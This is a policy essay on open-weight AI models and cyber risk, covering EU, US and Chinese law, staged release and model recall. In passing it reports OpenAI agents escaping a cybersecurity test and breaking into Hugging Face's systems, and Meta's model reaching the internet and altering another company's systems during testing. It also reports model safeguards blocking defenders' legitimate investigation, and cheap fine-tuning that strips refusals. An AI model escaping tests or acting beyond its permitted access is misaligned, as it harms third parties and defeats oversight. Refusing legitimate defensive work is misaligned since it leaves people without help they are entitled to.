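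Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October" had become public. He still largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead. He also pointed out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox, but a criminal with the same page would still have to get people to visit it.

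Lambert's observation is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that the damage would be obvious. It is weaker evidence that criminals aren't using GLM-5.3, because they can run it privately and investigators can rarely trace an attack to a particular model. Two months is also a short time, especially for organised groups that need to build the model into their other tools. The flaws disclosed in October don't show whether criminals are using it, because defenders also search for flaws, and a disclosure often means that someone found the flaw before an attacker could use it.

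### The benefits of openness

Openness has several kinds of benefits, and some are hard to measure, although in the example they are a single number to be compared with 58.75 or 13.75 units.

Outside researchers need the weights for some safety research, including some of AISI's own. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Lambert considers openness the foundation of education and scientific progress, and expects it to make AI safer in the long run. Some experts compare open models with Linux, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs, though the comparison holds better for finding flaws than for repairing them.

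Running a model on one's own computers also protects privacy. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' messages to Claude, which those customers would have avoided by running the companies' open models themselves.

Open models also cost less, partly because any cloud company can offer them and compete on price. In AISI's tests, tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus and $6.12 with GLM. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. At these lower prices, small companies and criminals alike can afford to do far more. There is little research on what open models contribute to the economy. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long term. This suggests that open models could also contribute a lot, but they may differ from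 software in this too.

Some supporters of open models care less about price than about who controls the technology. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 study of open-sourcing advanced models, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, she thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing an extreme concentration of power. Safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow could increase that concentration.

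Defenders particularly need models that don't refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its questions, because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A provider could solve this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but a company in an emergency may not have time to apply for it.

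Open models also free their users from dependence on a provider. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off everyone who used Claude Fable 5. The next day, Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought the launch was timed to take advantage of discontent with Anthropic. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, and no government or company can now take them away from someone who has a copy.

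Irreversibility is the main danger of open release, but it is also one of the benefits, because users can rely on a downloaded model that its developer can't recall. The ability to switch off dangerous copies remotely would reduce the expected loss, but it would also give the developer, or a government with power over the developer, the control that many people choose open models to avoid.

### Choosing between forms of access

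Publishing the weights immediately gives everyone these benefits soonest and makes sense for most models. A delay would reveal little dangerous ability in a small translation model, or in one that is clearly weaker than those already available. People agree about this more than the public arguments suggest. The essay on dri.es favours openness by default, but its author also expects that some open model will eventually make catastrophic harm much easier. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied wanting to ban open models. He wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

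Staged release suits models whose danger is uncertain. The developer first shares the model with a few partners, then offers it as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if the earlier stages go well. Many experts support this approach, according to MIT Technology Review. Özcan and colleagues want each step towards openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than on a company's principles or commercial needs.

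The release of GLM-5.3 followed this pattern only in part. Z.ai said it would publish the weights once the safety evaluations were complete, but it also announced in advance that these would take about two weeks. Promising a date makes it embarrassing to cancel the release, but the tests can save much only if a bad result would stop it. In the example, the delay alone would save 2.5 units. Interconnects argues that such precautions, including the delay, barely matter when open weights are coming anyway, if not from Z.ai then from someone else. This is a fair criticism of a two-week delay by one company, but it's less convincing against a delay of several months during which defenders have access to the model, because they can then repair some of the software it would be able to attack.

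Anthropic tried something closer to that with its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The trusted organisations in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The weights of GLM-5.3, which by Anthropic's own account gave everyone comparable abilities, came out 143 days after the Mythos announcement. The defenders' head start therefore lasted less than five months, which fits the gap that AISI measured.

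Vetted access of this kind lets the company correct or withdraw the model later, but the company also decides who counts as trustworthy. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a hospital in a poor country, may be left with weaker tools than a large American bank. Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them, and 10,000 flaws are a lot for maintainers to fix. Z.ai offers to use its models to scan open-source projects for bugs, which reaches some of the people a small programme would miss.

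A developer can also keep a model hosted indefinitely. This lets it keep responding to misuse of that model, but it doesn't keep the same abilities from the public for long. A commentator for Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and wants governments to focus on improving cybersecurity. That may be right over several years, but over several months a developer that keeps its weights private can still delay criminals from getting an equally capable model, as long as its competitors are behind.

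A developer that starts by hosting a model can still publish its weights later. Once equally capable open models are available, publishing the weights would give criminals little extra help, and researchers could still learn from studying the model.

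## How laws treat released models and released software

Z.ai chose when to publish GLM-5.3, and Anthropic chose who could use its first Mythos model. Governments have begun to limit such choices. The European Union has gone furthest. It has one law on digital products in general and another on AI, and they treat released software and released models quite differently.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

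The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers "products with digital elements", from phone apps to network equipment. Companies that sell such products must deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years. Where possible, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out.

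A company that learns its product doesn't meet the security requirements must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the company does nothing, national authorities can order a recall, and the European Commission can do so in urgent cases. They can also recall a product that complies with the law if it still poses a serious risk, for example to people's health. Breaking the main rules can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

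Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then come under it only if someone substantially modifies them later. But since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, including older ones.

The Act places lighter duties on the people who maintain free software. An organisation that supports an open-source project, as the Apache Software Foundation does for Log4j, must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it. Companies that build the free component into products they sell have heavier duties. They must repair flaws in the component and share any fix they write with its maintainers.

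This would have helped with Log4Shell, since most copies of Log4j were inside other products. Manufacturers must also list the components in each product, but only those they included directly, and Log4j often came inside another component. The Act cannot make anyone install an update.

An app that contains a model counts as a product under the Act, but it is unclear whether a file of weights alone does. Either way, the Act is about security flaws, which it defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A fraudster who has a chat model write a deceptive email is not attacking the model, so the developer has no such flaw to repair.

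### What the AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model usually counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it would qualify.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider and must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. They also don't need a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

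Many models that people call open don't qualify for the exemption. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) rule out licences that allow only research or that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has such a user limit, so it presumably wouldn't qualify. A licence may still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

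Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, criticise the exemption because a developer can get it without being open about its datasets. The training summary partly answers this criticism, since open models need one too. But a summary doesn't let outsiders check, for instance, what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act considers to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model that has similar abilities or impact. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

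Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change these dates.

Article 53 of the AI Act has no equivalent to the five years of security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. For models with systemic risk, the Commission expects providers to keep reducing risks for as long as a model is in use. This is realistic for a hosted model. Özcan and colleagues note that the AI Act's voluntary code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of downloaded weights after release. The code instead emphasises safeguards and documentation before release.

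### Ordering the recall of a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict distribution of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Another article lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and can make any promises the provider offers in them binding. It seems to prefer talks. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, officials have mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and intend to keep formal powers for cases where cooperation fails.

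Such an order could work within hours for a hosted model, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 did. If the Commission instead ordered OpenAI to recall gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop distributing the model and urge users to delete their copies, but it couldn't make them do so.

OpenAI might nevertheless have obeyed the order. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines recalling an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return, or to take it out of service or disable it, so a failed attempt could still count as a recall. The definition concerns AI systems and may not apply to models in the same way, but the copies would be hard to reach under any definition.

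An order under Article 93 would also not reach most of the people who could make it more effective. Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's website, the provider is the developer, not the website. The order would therefore go to OpenAI, and Hugging Face could keep hosting copies unless another law or its own policies stopped it.

The power to restrict distribution is more useful before the weights are public. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training its model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate this number before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The Commission can therefore know about a very large model months before its release, while a restriction could still keep the weights private.

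### Who answers for a modified model

Most people who have modified OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b have no connection to the company. The European Commission's guidelines count a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

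For the 8-billion-weight model, the line is:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. To cross the threshold, the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. At the rental prices used earlier, that would cost about $500,000, compared with $1 for the fine-tuning.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. Most fine-tuning falls below even the lower threshold. Training a 32-billion-weight student model on DeepSeek's reasoning examples took an estimated 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting the work of writing the examples. The lower threshold is 43 times as high, although the student ended up better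 at mathematics than OpenAI's o1-mini.

The European Commission made the test relative so that it would treat small and large models alike, because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the threshold and describes the test as mainly meant for the future.

Counting computation is a poor way to find dangerous modifications, because they can take very little of it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. The Cyber Resilience Act has a better test for software. Someone who changes a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change affects the product's security or intended purpose. The amount of work doesn't matter, so deleting one line could be enough if it opens a security hole.

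The computation test still has some merit. Under it, a clinic that trains a model on its letters doesn't have to work out whether it has become an AI developer. A stricter test might also cover few of the people it was meant for. Both laws apply only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which probably excludes a hobbyist who uploads an altered model under a false name. If the original model posed no systemic risk, becoming its provider would mostly mean writing documents.

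The line is also less firm than it looks. The FAQ presents it as the condition for becoming a provider, but the guidelines call it indicative. Neither text is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog about technology law, interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment. In principle, the Commission could decide that someone who removed the safeguards from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk, even if removing them cost almost nothing.

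The AI Act's rules on systems for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, apply to repurposing regardless of how much computation it took. A company that turns a general chat model into such a system can become responsible for meeting strict requirements. A system may also count as high-risk if its developer advertises it for every purpose without excluding the high-risk ones. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed most of these requirements until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for safety components in products.

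The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems built to produce this material, systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system to make it. It directly addresses the best-documented misuse of open image models. It is hard to say what counts as a reasonable measure when users can remove a model's safeguards, and the makers of open image generators will probably be the first to face this question.

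### The United States

American policy on open weights has changed direction several times without producing a lasting restriction. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published a report on open weights at President Biden's request. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and be ready to act if the risks grew. Nobel and colleagues call the report the most thorough policy document on the subject, but criticize it for considering little besides the weights.

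In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Published weights were exempt. The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now, and American export law has long exempted published information. The rule therefore applied only to weights that their owners already had good reason to keep secret. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

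The argument returned in the summer of 2026, when Chinese developers published models close to the best American ones. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open model up to then, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Anyone, including American companies, could download and modify it. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the proposed restrictions.

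The campaign seems to have won more than it asked for. The administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, about which little is public, and apparently left out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, by MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but argues that they need the same review as closed ones. It gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and it would be odd if that exempted it from testing.

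Before an open model is released, reviewers can measure what it does without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the only time when a bad result can stop publication. It is also the best answer to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a version without safeguards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but not very convincing, since the provider of a closed model can respond afterwards.

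As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to prevent an American company from publishing model weights, or an American from downloading Chinese ones. The government's strongest tool remains the threat of export controls. In June, it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a hosted model that Anthropic could switch off.

### China's draft export controls

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to open and closed models. They deal mainly with the content models produce, intellectual property and users' rights. Özcan and colleagues find little in them about unexpected dangerous abilities.

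In October 2026 the government proposed new export controls. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates or alters malicious software, and restrict the export of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The draft was open for public comment.

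Whether it would apply to published weights depends on two questions that the reported terms leave open: whether a general model counts as a tool for finding flaws, and whether putting a file on a public website counts as exporting it. GLM-5.3 is very good at finding flaws, but Z.ai offers it for programming and much else. American law exempts published information from export controls, but China could choose differently. If China answered yes to both questions, Chinese developers might need permission to publish their strongest models, and much of the world's supply of advanced open weights would depend on a Chinese licensing office.

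Only days after the proposal, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It must have started filtering the training data well before then, so the proposal itself is very unlikely to have been the cause, though the company may have known it was coming.

### Where the law can act

A government that wants to limit misuse of a model can regulate the developer or several groups of people who handle the model later.

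| Who the law addresses | What it can still stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Publication, or publication without testing | Developers in other countries; models made by distillation |
| Platform, such as Hugging Face | Easy downloads of the original and of altered versions | File-sharing networks, foreign websites and copies people already have |
| Cloud provider | Ready-made access to the model, and rented processors for customers the provider has checked | People with their own hardware; less careful providers |
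| Modifier | Sale of altered versions by known companies | Anonymous uploaders |
| User | Crimes that investigators can trace, and some others through deterrence | Private use that nobody detects |

Only a rule for developers can prevent the first copy of a model's weights from becoming public, so it is the most powerful kind of rule for released weights. It is also the least precise, because it keeps the model from hospitals and researchers as well as criminals. Rules for users are the most precise, but they take effect only after the harm has occurred.

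The choice also depends on the model's size. Cloud providers matter for Kimi K3.1 Pro but hardly at all for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on a gaming computer. For small image models that are already public, governments can mostly regulate only platforms and the people who make or share the images.

The same list would apply to ordinary software, but with more in the row for developers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a software company can still help the authorities after release because it can write a patch and often deliver it automatically.

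### Objections and replies

#### Enforcement across borders

Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, and that criminals abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that governments ban many things that some people still obtain, such as guns and child sexual abuse material. A ban would force a dangerous model off Hugging Face and the large cloud services, where most people would look for it.

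MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies and casual misusers. The comparison with guns is weaker for determined groups, because each gun has to be supplied separately, while one copy of a model can supply everybody. People kept sharing LLaMA after Meta sent takedown requests. A ban would be more useful against a large model than a small one, and in the first days after publication than a year later.

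For foreign models, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers and using access to the American market as an incentive to comply. The EU already sets conditions for access to its market. A foreign developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU, but a company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider. This gives businesses a reason to avoid models from developers that ignore the rules. A criminal who runs a model at home has no such reason, because they aren't selling anything in the EU.

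#### Free expression

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge, and there is a precedent from software. During the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it counted posting the source code online as an export. A law professor, Peter Junger, sued, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

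Weights are a harder case than source code, which people can read, because nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do learn from studying weights with the right tools, and they publish them alongside papers as part of their scientific work. No American court seems to have decided whether weights are protected.

Speech protection wouldn't rule out all regulation. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A narrow law about models that can carry out serious attacks might survive on similar grounds, while a general licence requirement for publishing models would be much harder to defend. The order did not stop copies of DeCSS from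 spreading widely.

#### Concentration of power

Legislators can set the threshold high enough to reduce the danger that only the largest companies can afford to follow safety rules. At the prices used earlier, the 10²⁵ operations that mark the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk would cost about $21 million, so a developer that reaches it can probably pay for some testing. A university that fine-tunes a published model stays far below it. Nobel and colleagues add that openness does not guarantee protection against concentration, because technology giants can also use it to strengthen their position.

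Letting a government block releases also concentrates power in that government. Officials could delay releases from companies they disliked or favour companies that supported them. The AI Act provides some protection against this. Before the Commission rejects a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, it must show the provider a draft of the decision and hear its reply, and it must give reasons. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The American review offers much less protection, since outsiders don't know its criteria and can't check whether officials treat companies alike.
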